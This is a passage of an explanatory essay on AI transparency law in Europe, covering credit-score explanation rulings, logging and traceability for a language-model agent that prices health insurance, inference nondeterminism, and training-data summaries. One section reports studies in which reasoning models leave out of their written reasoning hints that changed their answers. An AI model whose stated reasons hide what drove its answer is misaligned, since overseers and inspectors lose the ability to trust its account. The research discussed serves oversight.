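SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to Dresden. But the judges also described what it would owe someone a score had actually harmed. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria it uses to rate each type of data, how it weighs the types against one another, and obvious puzzles such as the widely differing scores. A list of data types with ratings would not be enough. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the judges also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected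 algorithm.

This is more demanding than the single counterfactual that the Court of Justice thought might be enough. Even so, the judges held that the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is, so SCHUFA could fully explain its weights without showing that the scores predict anything.

The right also arises only when a score has had consequences, as Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), held in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and the data protection authority later ordered the credit agency to explain its method. A lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because companies rely on such scores in decisions about customers. The higher court overturned that ruling because nobody had established that any decision about the man followed the lookup.

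Someone who can't see inside a bank will find it hard to prove that a score caused a refusal, so the German judges made it easier. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company turned the person down at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. In 2025, a regional court had already presumed this where the company pays for the scores (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025).

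Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), welcomes the presumption but objects that people can see how a system works only after they have lost the loan or the flat. She thinks this reduces a democratic right of control to a tool for limiting damage. The restriction follows fairly naturally if an explanation is meant to help someone contest a decision. However, it means that individual requests will rarely uncover a faulty model before it has harmed people, so authorities would have to do that.

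### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has long argued that organisations should stop explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high and use models that people can read in the first place. The loan model can become a scorecard without changing a single decision:

- one point for each percentage point of income that goes on repayments
- 16 points for each missed payment
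- minus two points for each year at the present address
- refusal above 25.3 points

The applicant has 30 − 2 = 28 points, so the bank refuses him. Anyone can check this by hand. He can also compare himself with anyone he likes, so the bank's choice of reference no longer matters. Lenders used scorecards like this long before they had machine learning. Four such lines would probably count as concise and intelligible, even though they are a formula, because the Court objected to formulas that people can't understand.

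Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She argues that on data like a lender's, with a table of meaningful inputs, a carefully built readable model often comes close to an opaque one. A bank can check this by fitting both to the same records and comparing them. Suppose an opaque model gets 910 of 1,000 test loans right and a readable one gets 900. If exactly one of the two was right on 50 of those loans, the margin of error on the difference of ten is about 14 loans either way, so the bank can't conclude that the opaque model is better. On 100,000 loans, the same one-point difference in accuracy would be clear. The bank would then have to weigh one extra mistake per hundred applicants against being able to explain every decision.

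Some evidence suggests that the industry can accept this. Since the spring, SCHUFA has been moving to a new score based on twelve criteria. It describes the score as more transparent, though Hubrig doubts that it is. SCHUFA was also under pressure from the courts, so the move is weak evidence of how much accuracy the new score loses.

A scorecard with 200 lines is hardly more useful to an applicant than a formula, and images or free text don't come as a short list of meaningful inputs. Staff could read Amsterdam's welfare model, but reading it did not show them that its bias would reverse in the pilot. A readable model shows how it uses each input, but not whether it should use that input or whether it treats groups fairly.

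### Explaining without opening the model

A lender that wants to keep its model secret can rely on the Court's remark that it may be enough to tell applicants how different data would have changed the result. Counterfactual explanations suit this purpose well. They need no reference applicant, most people understand them immediately, and they work for opaque models too.

They are also easier to verify than other explanations. An authority can enter the applicant's data with €200 more income, run the model and see whether the answer changes. It doesn't need to understand the model, but it must be sure that it has the one that made the decision. This check would probably have helped CK, because running her data through the model would have shown that the "very good" standing the agency reported was not the result behind her refusal. A language model's written reasoning can't be checked this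 directly.

But a bank can still be selective with true counterfactuals. It can mention income and leave out the address, just as it could choose a convenient reference applicant. A rule could require one counterfactual for each input that the applicant could change and one for each that might raise concerns about discrimination, but this would reveal more of the model. From the €200 and the 17 months, a competitor could work out that a year at an address counts about as much as two percentage points of repayments. With enough such answers, the competitor could reconstruct the whole scorecard, so the bank would again have to argue about trade secrets before an authority or a court.

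"You would have been accepted" describes the model on the day of the decision, but the applicant may also take it as a promise. If he gets a pay rise and applies again after the bank has refitted the model, the bank may refuse him anyway.

Credit agencies face a further problem because they often don't make the final decision. Dun & Bradstreet could tell CK what her score would have been with different data. But to tell her whether she would then have got the phone contract, it would need to know what score the operator required, which the operator might regard as its own trade secret.

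## Traceability: reconstructing what a language-model agent did from its logs

An authority has to run the model that made a decision to check a counterfactual explanation of it, so it must first identify that model. Article 12 of the AI Act should make this possible by requiring high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, with a level of traceability "appropriate" to their purpose.

Article 12 of the AI Act specifies the minimum that logs must record for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search a crowd for wanted people. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the article states only the purposes the logs must serve. They must help people notice risks and major changes to the system, and help providers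 and deployers monitor it in use.

### What the draft standard requires

JTC 21's draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1 (May 2026), defines traceability broadly as the ability to trace a system and its history from specification to retirement, a definition it takes from the quality management standard. A note gives the word a much narrower meaning for Article 12. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" to verify that it conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

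Traceability in this sense is easier to test than most of the Act's terms. A provider could run its system 50 times, secretly change the version or the instructions in ten of the runs, and ask an inspector to identify those ten from the logs. But the definition leaves out the reasons for an output, which many people would expect "traceable" to include.

The draft defines an event as a change of state of any type, including an expected change that does not happen. An employee's failure to approve a decision would therefore count. Its general list has four kinds of event:

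- changes in inputs, such as a sensor reading or an alarm from a connected device
- changes in performance, accuracy or the use of computing resources
- changes in security status
- changes in data storage, data quality and data integrity

These examples suit a machine with sensors better than a program that reads documents and writes text. The draft sorts the events to log by purpose. Some help people analyse hazardous situations or notice a possible substantial modification, and others help the provider or deployer monitor the system. Providers must keep reassessing which events to log.

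The draft lets the provider choose the level of traceability, but the provider must also check the hazardous situations it has identified against a table of characteristics, each of which can add requirements. The first is whether any of the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The amount of logging therefore depends on the provider's own risk analysis, and a hazard the provider overlooked leads to no extra logging. Continual reassessment may catch some of these hazards.

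The draft went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and Serbia's standards institute lists a 12-week ballot. The text was unfinished in October. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, six months before the rules for Annex III uses begin to apply.

The European draft also depends on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international text supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. According to the catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the international text sets common requirements for logs and a model for organising the information in them. Its European publication is planned for 14 June 2027, two weeks after the planned date for the draft that refers to it. It had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, so it may well come out earlier.

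### An agent that prices health insurance

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps, calls other software (its "tools") and uses the results. Suppose a software company builds an agent on a language model rented from the model's developer, and sells the agent to an insurer to prepare quotes for supplementary health cover. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in health insurance among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the agent is high-risk. The software company is its provider and the insurer is its deployer.

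The model's developer might also have high-risk duties. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that under draft Commission guidance, companies that sell access to language models or agent platforms have those duties unless their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. Many developers will probably exclude such uses. The software company would then have to find a developer whose terms allow insurance pricing.

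A 52-year-old woman applies for cover, and her form mentions treatment for back pain in 2023. The agent looks up the insurer's underwriting manual, which puts chronic back conditions in risk class 3 and single episodes in class 2. It chooses class 3, runs the tariff calculator and drafts a quote for €117 a month, which an employee approves. A thorough log would contain roughly this:

| Item | Entry |
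|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifiers of the language model and the agent software |
| Instructions | The software company's text telling the agent how to work, version 17 |
| Input | The application form, including the line about back pain |
| Retrieved documents | Two pages of the underwriting manual, eighth edition |
| Tool calls | Tariff calculator: age 52, class 3; result €117 |
| Output | The draft quote and a cover letter |
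| Human review | Employee number 311 opened the quote at 10:04:10 and approved it at 10:04:19 |

The woman complains about the price, and an inspector examines the log.

| Inspector's question | Can the log settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the version that the provider sold produce this quote? | Yes, if the identifiers point to one fixed version |
| Did the agent stay within its intended purpose? | Mostly, by comparing the run with the instructions for use |
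| Did it read the current manual? | Yes |
| Did the calculator work? | Yes: a base price of €90 × 1.3 for class 3 is €117 |
| Did an employee review the quote? | Yes, for nine seconds, but not how carefully |
| Why did the agent choose class 3? | No |
| Would a different name or wording have led to class 2? | No, this needs new runs |
| Does the agent treat some groups worse than others? | No, this needs many customers' results and data on their groups |

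The log explains much of the price, because the calculator is ordinary code and the inspector can redo its arithmetic. Only the choice of class, which costs the woman €27 a month, remains unexplained. The log doesn't show why the model treated "back pain in 2023" as a chronic condition, and the explanation methods from the loan example can't easily show this either, because the agent read several pages of text.

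The software company could narrow the gap by giving the model less to decide. The model would only extract facts from the form, such as the number of episodes and their dates, and a written rule would use them to assign a class. The inspector could then check the extracted facts against the form and see where the mistake happened. This works less well when the form is ambiguous or the manual leaves room for judgement, and those are probably the cases where an insurer most wants a language model.

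### Why a second run may give another price

The inspector could feed the recorded inputs back into the agent and watch what it does. She would also feed in the recorded results of the tool calls, since the manual or the tariff may have changed. Even then, the agent may produce a different quote, for three reasons.

One reason a repeated run can give a different result is sampling. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives class 3 a probability of 70% and class 2 a probability of 30%, the woman's price depends partly on chance. In principle, the provider can make the run repeatable by turning sampling off, so that the software always takes the most probable token, or by recording the starting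 number for the random draws.

In practice, rounding can make a rerun differ from the original. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can give a different result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 after each addition and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model needs billions of additions for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first.

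The order of the additions changes because servers process several customers' requests together, in batches. The software splits long sums among the chip's processing units differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) identifies this as the main reason the same request can get different answers. When He repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last digit, which contradicts many engineers' explanation that the processing units finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received the same set of requests would also give the same answers. The inspector would therefore have to recreate how the server had batched other customers' requests at the time. The software company can't log this because it rents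 the model.

He then asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with sampling off. He got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Both birthplaces are correct, and the experiment counted only differences in wording, so it doesn't show how often an insurance price would change. But an agent's runs have more chances to diverge than a model's single answer. A different word in a search can bring up a different page of the manual, and every later step then starts from that page. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out intermediate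 steps before they answer. Small rounding differences early in the text can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

He fixed this by rewriting the three operations that involve long sums so that the additions always happen in the same order, whatever the batch size. To add up 1,000 items, the software might normally divide them into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer pieces when it is busy. The new version always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

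The repeatable version was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, the standard software handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement, which is still about 60% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimising it, so the gap could narrow. An insurer might accept the delay anyway, since few customers would mind waiting eight seconds for a quote instead of five.

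But only the company that runs the server can install the fix, and the fix doesn't guarantee the same result on different hardware or software. A model's output also depends on the number and type of chips it runs on. If the inspector arrives three years later, the developer may have replaced all its chips.

The third reason is that a developer can change the model behind a name without changing the name. If the log records only the name, the inspector can't tell which model ran. The agent would then fail even the draft's narrow definition of traceability, because nobody could verify that the version sold had produced the quote. (The update may also count as a "substantial modification", which can require a new conformity assessment.) The software company can ask for a version that the developer promises not to change, but the developer may later withdraw it. With an open model, the company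 can keep its own copy and a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that would almost certainly change if the file did.

### What repeated runs can show

An exact replay would confirm that the log is genuine and complete, but the inspector would see the agent choose class 3 again without learning why.

She could learn more by running the agent many times and changing the input. Suppose she runs it 100 times on the original application and gets class 3 in 70 runs. She then deletes the line about back pain and gets class 3 in five of another 100 runs. The difference is 65 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ten points, so the line clearly affects the classification. She could also replace "back pain in 2023" with "one episode of back pain in 2023", or change the woman's name.

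This method tolerates sampling and rounding because it compares how often outcomes occur. In this example, it also shows that 30% of identical applicants would have paid €90, which a single log cannot show. The insurer may find that hard to defend, whatever the cause.

Rerunning the agent with some details changed shows how it tends to behave, but not what happened at 10:04 that morning. The inspector also needs the same model version, and she has to guess which details to change. She can try every line of a one-page form, but for an 80-page medical file she would need a clue about where to start, and the obvious place to look for one is the model's own account.

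### Whether the model's written reasoning can fill the gap

Reasoning models write notes, often thousands of words long, before the answer the user sees. The agent's notes might read "treatment for back pain suggests a chronic condition, so class 3 applies". If the log includes such notes, the inspector seems to have the agent's reason for choosing class 3.

An investigator can rely on a model's written reasoning only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it states the factors that determined the answer. Researchers test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

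In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models often left out the hint, and mentioned some kinds of hint only 25% of the time. It also cites newer work, "Reasoning Theater", which looked at models' internal activity and found that they sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning that no longer affects it.

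Results on more recent models are better but uneven. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on open reasoning models from several developers. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases when Claude Sonnet judged the texts, and in 82.6% when a combination of pattern matching and other language models did. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appealed to someone's opinion. Perhaps one method counted any mention of the opinion while the other looked for an admission that it had affected the answer. Whatever the reason, a regulator that required 75% faithfulness would pass or fail these models depending on which method it used.

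Across all the model families, the models were less likely to disclose social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. This matters for the insurance case because an insurance file is more likely to contain a colleague's remark than a stolen answer key. If a sales manager had written "I'd expect class 3 here" on the form, the agent might follow the remark and then cite only the back pain when explaining its choice.

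The notes are a better source than the answer the user sees. Both 2026 papers found that models mention a hint more often in their hidden reasoning than in the text they show the user, so the cover letter to the woman would be more likely than the notes to leave out the manager's remark. This is a reason to log the notes, but the software company can do so only if the model's developer provides them in full.

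Nobody has measured whether the 69.7% rate holds for insurance agents. If it did, the notes would leave out the manager's remark in about 30 of every 100 quotes that the remark had changed. The notes would be too unreliable to use as evidence in a dispute, but reliable enough to suggest what to investigate. The inspector could see that the notes mention back pain and use repeated runs to test whether it affected the price. To find factors that the notes omit, she would have to look at the rest of the file. In this case, she would notice the manager's remark, delete it and see whether the price changed.

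### Health data in the log

The log that makes this possible contains the woman's medical history. The GDPR gives health data special protection. It also requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. An inspector would want them to collect more and keep it longer, because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter.

Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The draft standard's rule on irreversible harm could make this period much longer. Suppose the woman finds €117 too expensive, goes without cover and can't afford an operation three years later. If the provider counts this as irreversible harm, the insurer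 would have to keep her log for at least three years. Since the insurer can't tell in advance which applicants will be harmed this way, it would have to keep every applicant's log for that long.

A large store of medical histories is also attractive to thieves. Both draft logging standards cover privacy, and the international one covers security as well. But a standard can't remove the conflict for an agent whose decisions depend on people's health.

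The insurer can reduce the problem because much of the log is not about the woman. The model version, the instructions, the manual and the tariff are the same for every customer, and the insurer can keep them for as long as it likes. After six months, it could delete the text of her application form and keep only a digital fingerprint (a hash) of it. If she later produced her own copy, the insurer could use the hash to check whether it was the form the agent had read, but this would not work if she had lost her copy.

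The model's notes are harder to deal with because they can contain guesses about her health that she never wrote down, such as "possibly chronic", and she has no original to supply later. They are also personal data, so she could probably ask for a copy. An insurer might prefer not to keep such notes, which would serve data protection and also help the insurer in a dispute.

### Whether the narrow meaning is enough

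The draft's definition can reasonably leave out the woman's question, because Article 86 already gives her a right to an explanation and logs mainly serve other people. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish explainability from auditability, which is whether a system can be independently checked against set standards. In their view, auditability makes oversight possible even when nobody can explain the system, though a lack of explanations makes audits harder.

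Traceability in the narrow sense helps a lot in deciding who is liable. If the log shows that the insurer had added "when in doubt, choose the higher class" to the instructions, responsibility shifts towards the insurer. If it shows that the model's developer replaced the promised version, the software company can seek redress from the developer. If everything ran as sold, the software company can't blame the others for a bad agent. An inspector can tell these cases apart without knowing why the model chose class 3.

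She can often also establish that the price was wrong. The manual puts single episodes in class 2, so if the woman had only one, the agent made a mistake, whatever happened inside the model. Courts likewise don't need a theory of how an employee's brain works to find that the employee misapplied a rule.

Traceability in the narrow sense is also feasible. A company can record versions, instructions and tool calls with ordinary software, but nobody yet has a reliable method for recording a language model's reasons. A standard that required those reasons would either keep language models out of high-risk uses, which some people would welcome, or lead companies to submit the model's notes as if they were its reasons. Even the narrow kind takes discipline that many companies lack. Verma and colleagues list missing documentation and poor logging among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and note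 that developers often regard documentation as optional.

The argument is weakest when the version sold was the problem. If the agent puts 70% of people with a single episode of back pain in class 3, each of those runs conforms to the version sold and stays within its intended purpose, so the system is perfectly traceable in the draft's sense. A court could still correct the price, but only for customers who complained, and few would, because a customer who sees only her own quote has no reason to suspect a mistake. The provider or an authority would find the pattern if it looked for it in the logs of thousands of quotes.

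## Traceability: where a general-purpose model's training data came from

The inspector in the insurance example could identify the language model behind a quote, but she could not tell from the agent's log what the developer had trained that model on. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Most providers must also document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it.

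Providers must supply the summary with any model released since 2 August 2025, and they have until August 2027 to do so for older models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, enforces this requirement.

### What the template asks for

"Sufficiently detailed" is as open as the Act's other terms, but here the Commission defined it by publishing a form that providers must use. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for the following:

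| Field | What the provider discloses | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model version, any model it is based on, types of data, size in one of three bands, latest collection date, languages | Exact size and mix |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, meaning over 3% of the public data of its type (text, images and so on) | Names of smaller ones |
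| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which types of data | Who licensed what |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Crawled data | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, period, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Other domains, individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used chats or data from its other services, and which services | Details of what users wrote |
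| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that wrote it, and a description of any others | Amounts |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books | Titles |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Internal business details |

Small companies list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Under these thresholds, developers can leave a lot of training data unnamed. A developer that trained on 40 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would be only 2.5% of the total. The domain list covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. A provider that took the same pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, would only have to name and link to the archive. The size bands are also very broad. Maynard, a blogger who compares the summaries,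 found that a model with three billion parameters (the fitted numbers inside it) falls into the same band as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### How the Commission drew the line

Rights holders wanted to know whether developers had used their works, and developers wanted to keep the makeup of their training data secret. A recital in the Act had already favoured developers by calling for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The Commission received more than 430 responses to a consultation and later took comments from 111 organisations and other interested parties. A French culture ministry task force set out to write its own template, described in a report by CSPLA (2024), France's advisory council on copyright.

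As a compromise, the Commission requires providers to list domain names but not individual works. For unlisted domains, it recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they trained on content from a particular site. In *AI* (2025), a statement on the template, the European Federation of Journalists accused the Commission of caving in to Big Tech.

The recommendation that developers tell site owners whether they used their site may be the most useful part, but it is voluntary. A developer that can rank its domains by size can also look one up, and confirming that it used a site reveals very little about how it trained its model.

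The think tank Open Future argues in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that all major providers train on more or less the same public web, so their lists would look nearly identical. If that is right, most publishers can assume that developers used their sites, but an assumption may not be enough in court. The publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot, and the case became the first on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026). In a November opinion that advises the Court but does not bind it, Advocate General Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

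He did accept that the chatbot had presumably retrieved the articles from the web and used them to answer questions. The template covers only training, so it does not require providers to disclose this kind of use.

### What providers have published

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab give each summary two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and one for usefulness to people who want to act on it. The four summaries compared here are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for its open model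 Apertus 1.5.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | None | 18, with licences |
| Domains crawled | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | Sectors, such as "legal" | No details |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed others | Types of model only | Gemini 3 family, and unnamed others | No details |
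| Transparency / usefulness | C+ / D+ | C / D+ | C+ / C | B+ / A+ |

None of the four lists the domains, although the template explicitly asks for them.

Some of OpenAI's answers are also odd. The template has a yes-or-no question about whether the provider has licensed data from rights holders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that. It also gives the collection period for its crawler, GPTBot, as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026", although the company was founded in 2015. The dates may cover pages that someone else collected, but a publisher can't tell from them when GPTBot visited its site.

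### How complete the summaries are

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out the grading method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They split the template into 242 questions and gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 point, with more weight on important questions. In January 2026 they found only five documents to grade, including one that Microsoft had published without labelling it as a summary under the Act. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

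Enforcement changed this quickly. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries on 7 August, five days after the AI Office got its enforcement powers. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80, and the lab thinks summaries are missing for another 46 models.

The quality of the summaries has not kept up. Of the 64 graded so far, 11 got B+ or better for usefulness, and 27, including all those from OpenAI and Anthropic, got D+ or worse. In August, the lab reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages the model might have been trained on.

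The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, which can differ from how much a reader learns. Bria AI, which trains its image models only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness in the first assessment, partly because the template requires little information about licensed data. The Swiss institute ticked "yes" for crawlers and synthetic data and gave no details, but got an A+. Outsiders mostly can't check whether the answers are true.

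The AI Office could check more, but the European Commission limits it to checking whether the provider filled in the template correctly, not whether the provider used a particular work. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Many concerned copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

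### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers who follow the transparency chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice fill in a form about the model, including the type and origin of its data and how they selected it. They keep the form up to date and share parts of it with the AI Office on request and with companies that build on the model, but the public doesn't see it.

EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls, to exclude sites known for persistent piracy, and to obey robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not visit. They also agree to take steps against outputs that infringe copyright and to name a contact for complaints. The chapter sets no numerical limit on how often a model may reproduce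 protected text.

Signing the Code does not guarantee good data documentation. xAI signed only the safety chapter, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code and got D+ for usefulness. The Swiss institute got A+ without signing.

### Why a willing provider also struggles

Apertus shows how open a developer can be about training data if it wants to. The Swiss institute trained it on 17 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, publishes much of the code that prepares the data, and excludes datasets with restrictive licences. If a website had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, the institute also deleted that site's pages from crawls going back to 2013. According to slides from the Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), respecting opt-outs removed 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest.

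This filter removes text by website, so it can miss copies of a copyrighted work on other sites. If a newspaper blocks AI crawlers but someone has pasted one of its articles into a forum that allows them, the filter deletes the newspaper's copy and keeps the forum's. Developers also remove duplicates before training, and the copy they keep may not be the original. A record of that copy's web address would then point to the forum, and a search for the original text might miss the copy if the forum user had shortened the article.

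Licences raise a similar problem. The Apertus summary lists a set of 12 million images under the MIT licence, which is normally used for software, and a set of recordings from podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube under another software licence. Whoever compiles a dataset can license their own work on it, but usually not the photographs and recordings it contains. The summary also gives "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY" for a speech dataset, although the institute's policy excludes CC-BY-SA. The institute may have used only the permitted part, as it did with two other mixed datasets, but the summary doesn't show whether it did.

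The licences on hosting sites aren't reliable either. Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited many text datasets in 2023 and found that the sites often omitted the licence or gave the wrong one.

Training data is harder to trace when other models generated it. GPT-6 Astra was trained partly on text from GPT-5.6, so the sources of its data include whatever GPT-5.6 was trained on. OpenAI doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.6 generated the text. The AI Accountability Lab has found a summary for the Luna version, but not for Terra or Sol.

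The same happens when a company fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing one further on new data. The company has to describe only the data it added and name the original model. If the original came out before August 2025, it may have no summary until 2027. Other documentation is often missing too. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the standard description of a model and how its developer made it.

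### Which data caused an output

A novelist who recognises her plot in a chatbot's story wants to know whether her book caused the resemblance, and she could not learn that from even a complete list of training sources.

In principle, an experiment could answer this. The developer removes her book from the data, trains the model again and compares the two models:

effect of the book = *f*(model trained on everything) − *f*(model trained on everything except the book)

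Here *f* could be the probability that the model gives to the disputed passage. If that probability is 2% when the training data includes the book and 0.1% when it doesn't, including the book makes the passage 20 times as likely.

Nobody can do this for every document. At 1,000 tokens per document, Apertus's training text would amount to 17 billion documents, and each would need its own training run. The results can also be misleading. If the data contains three copies of the book, removing one may change nothing, so each copy would seem to have no effect even though the model learned the plot from the three together. Two training runs can also differ by chance, which could easily hide the effect of one document in billions.

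Researchers therefore estimate the effect without retraining. The best-known method, influence functions, asks how the model's parameters would shift if a document counted for slightly less. With *n* documents, the estimated change in *f* after removing document *d* is

(1/*n*) × ∇*f* · H⁻¹∇ℓ(*d*)

The term ∇ℓ(*d*) describes how the training loss on the document *d* changes with each parameter. H describes how sharply the loss over all the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, and ∇*f* describes how the model's output changes with each parameter.

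For example, a model's only parameter might be the average of five records: 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60. The average is 20. If the penalty is half the squared error, H is 1 and ∇ℓ for the last record is 20 − 60 = −40. The formula predicts that removing this record would change the average by −40/5 = −8, to 12. The actual average without it is 10. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, and with thousands of records the difference would be negligible.

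The formula is much harder to apply to a language model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, so researchers replace it with a simpler approximation. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, and with large models it usually stops before that.

These methods have had mixed results in tests. Zhe Li and colleagues found in 2024 that influence functions did poorly on language models in most of the settings they tried. The same year, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google applied a related method to a model with eight billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but their method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. So the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that taught the model to give it. Checking whether an estimate is right would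 require retraining the model, which is too expensive for anyone to do with the largest models.

Anyone with the training data can more simply search it for passages that match an output word for word. But a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the output, and the search misses paraphrases. Matches are hard to find for Apertus because the institute deliberately trained it not to memorise long passages, leaving out about every fiftieth token as a prediction target. This protects authors from copying, but it also removes the most obvious sign that a model learned from their work.

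### What a company building on the model can document

From December 2027, Article 11 will require the software company that sells the insurance agent to have technical documentation. Where relevant, this must describe the training data and where it came from, any models from other companies, and how the software company used those models.

The company can fully document the model version it rents, its instructions to the model, any data it used for fine-tuning, and its tests. It can also attach the developer's public summary and whatever else the developer supplies under Article 53. But it can't document which medical texts the model was trained on, how many were out of date, or whether anyone had permission to use them.

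The European Commission hoped the summaries would help such companies judge how diverse the data is and guard against discrimination. The summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the data as multilingual "with strong English coverage". That doesn't help a company predict whether the model will misread a Romanian applicant's medical history, so it has to test for that itself.

The missing information can also make the tests unreliable. If the company uses 200 sample cases from a published underwriting textbook, the training data may have included the book and its answers, which would make the model's score too high. Because the company can't check the training data, it should write new cases and keep them offline.

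A company that builds on another company's model can ask the developer for more information about the training data. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance includes a form for customers' requests related to the Act, and the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. But a developer that considers its data a trade secret will probably not reveal much.

The company could also build on Apertus and name most of the sources, though the model would probably be less capable. Even then, the company could list the medical texts in the training data but couldn't show which of them led the agent to put a woman with one episode of back pain in class 3.

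## Safety: chest X-ray models that fail at a new hospital

A company that trains a model on medical images usually knows which hospitals supplied them, so it can document its data much better than the developer of a large language model can. But the company can't tell from this documentation how well the model will work at other hospitals.

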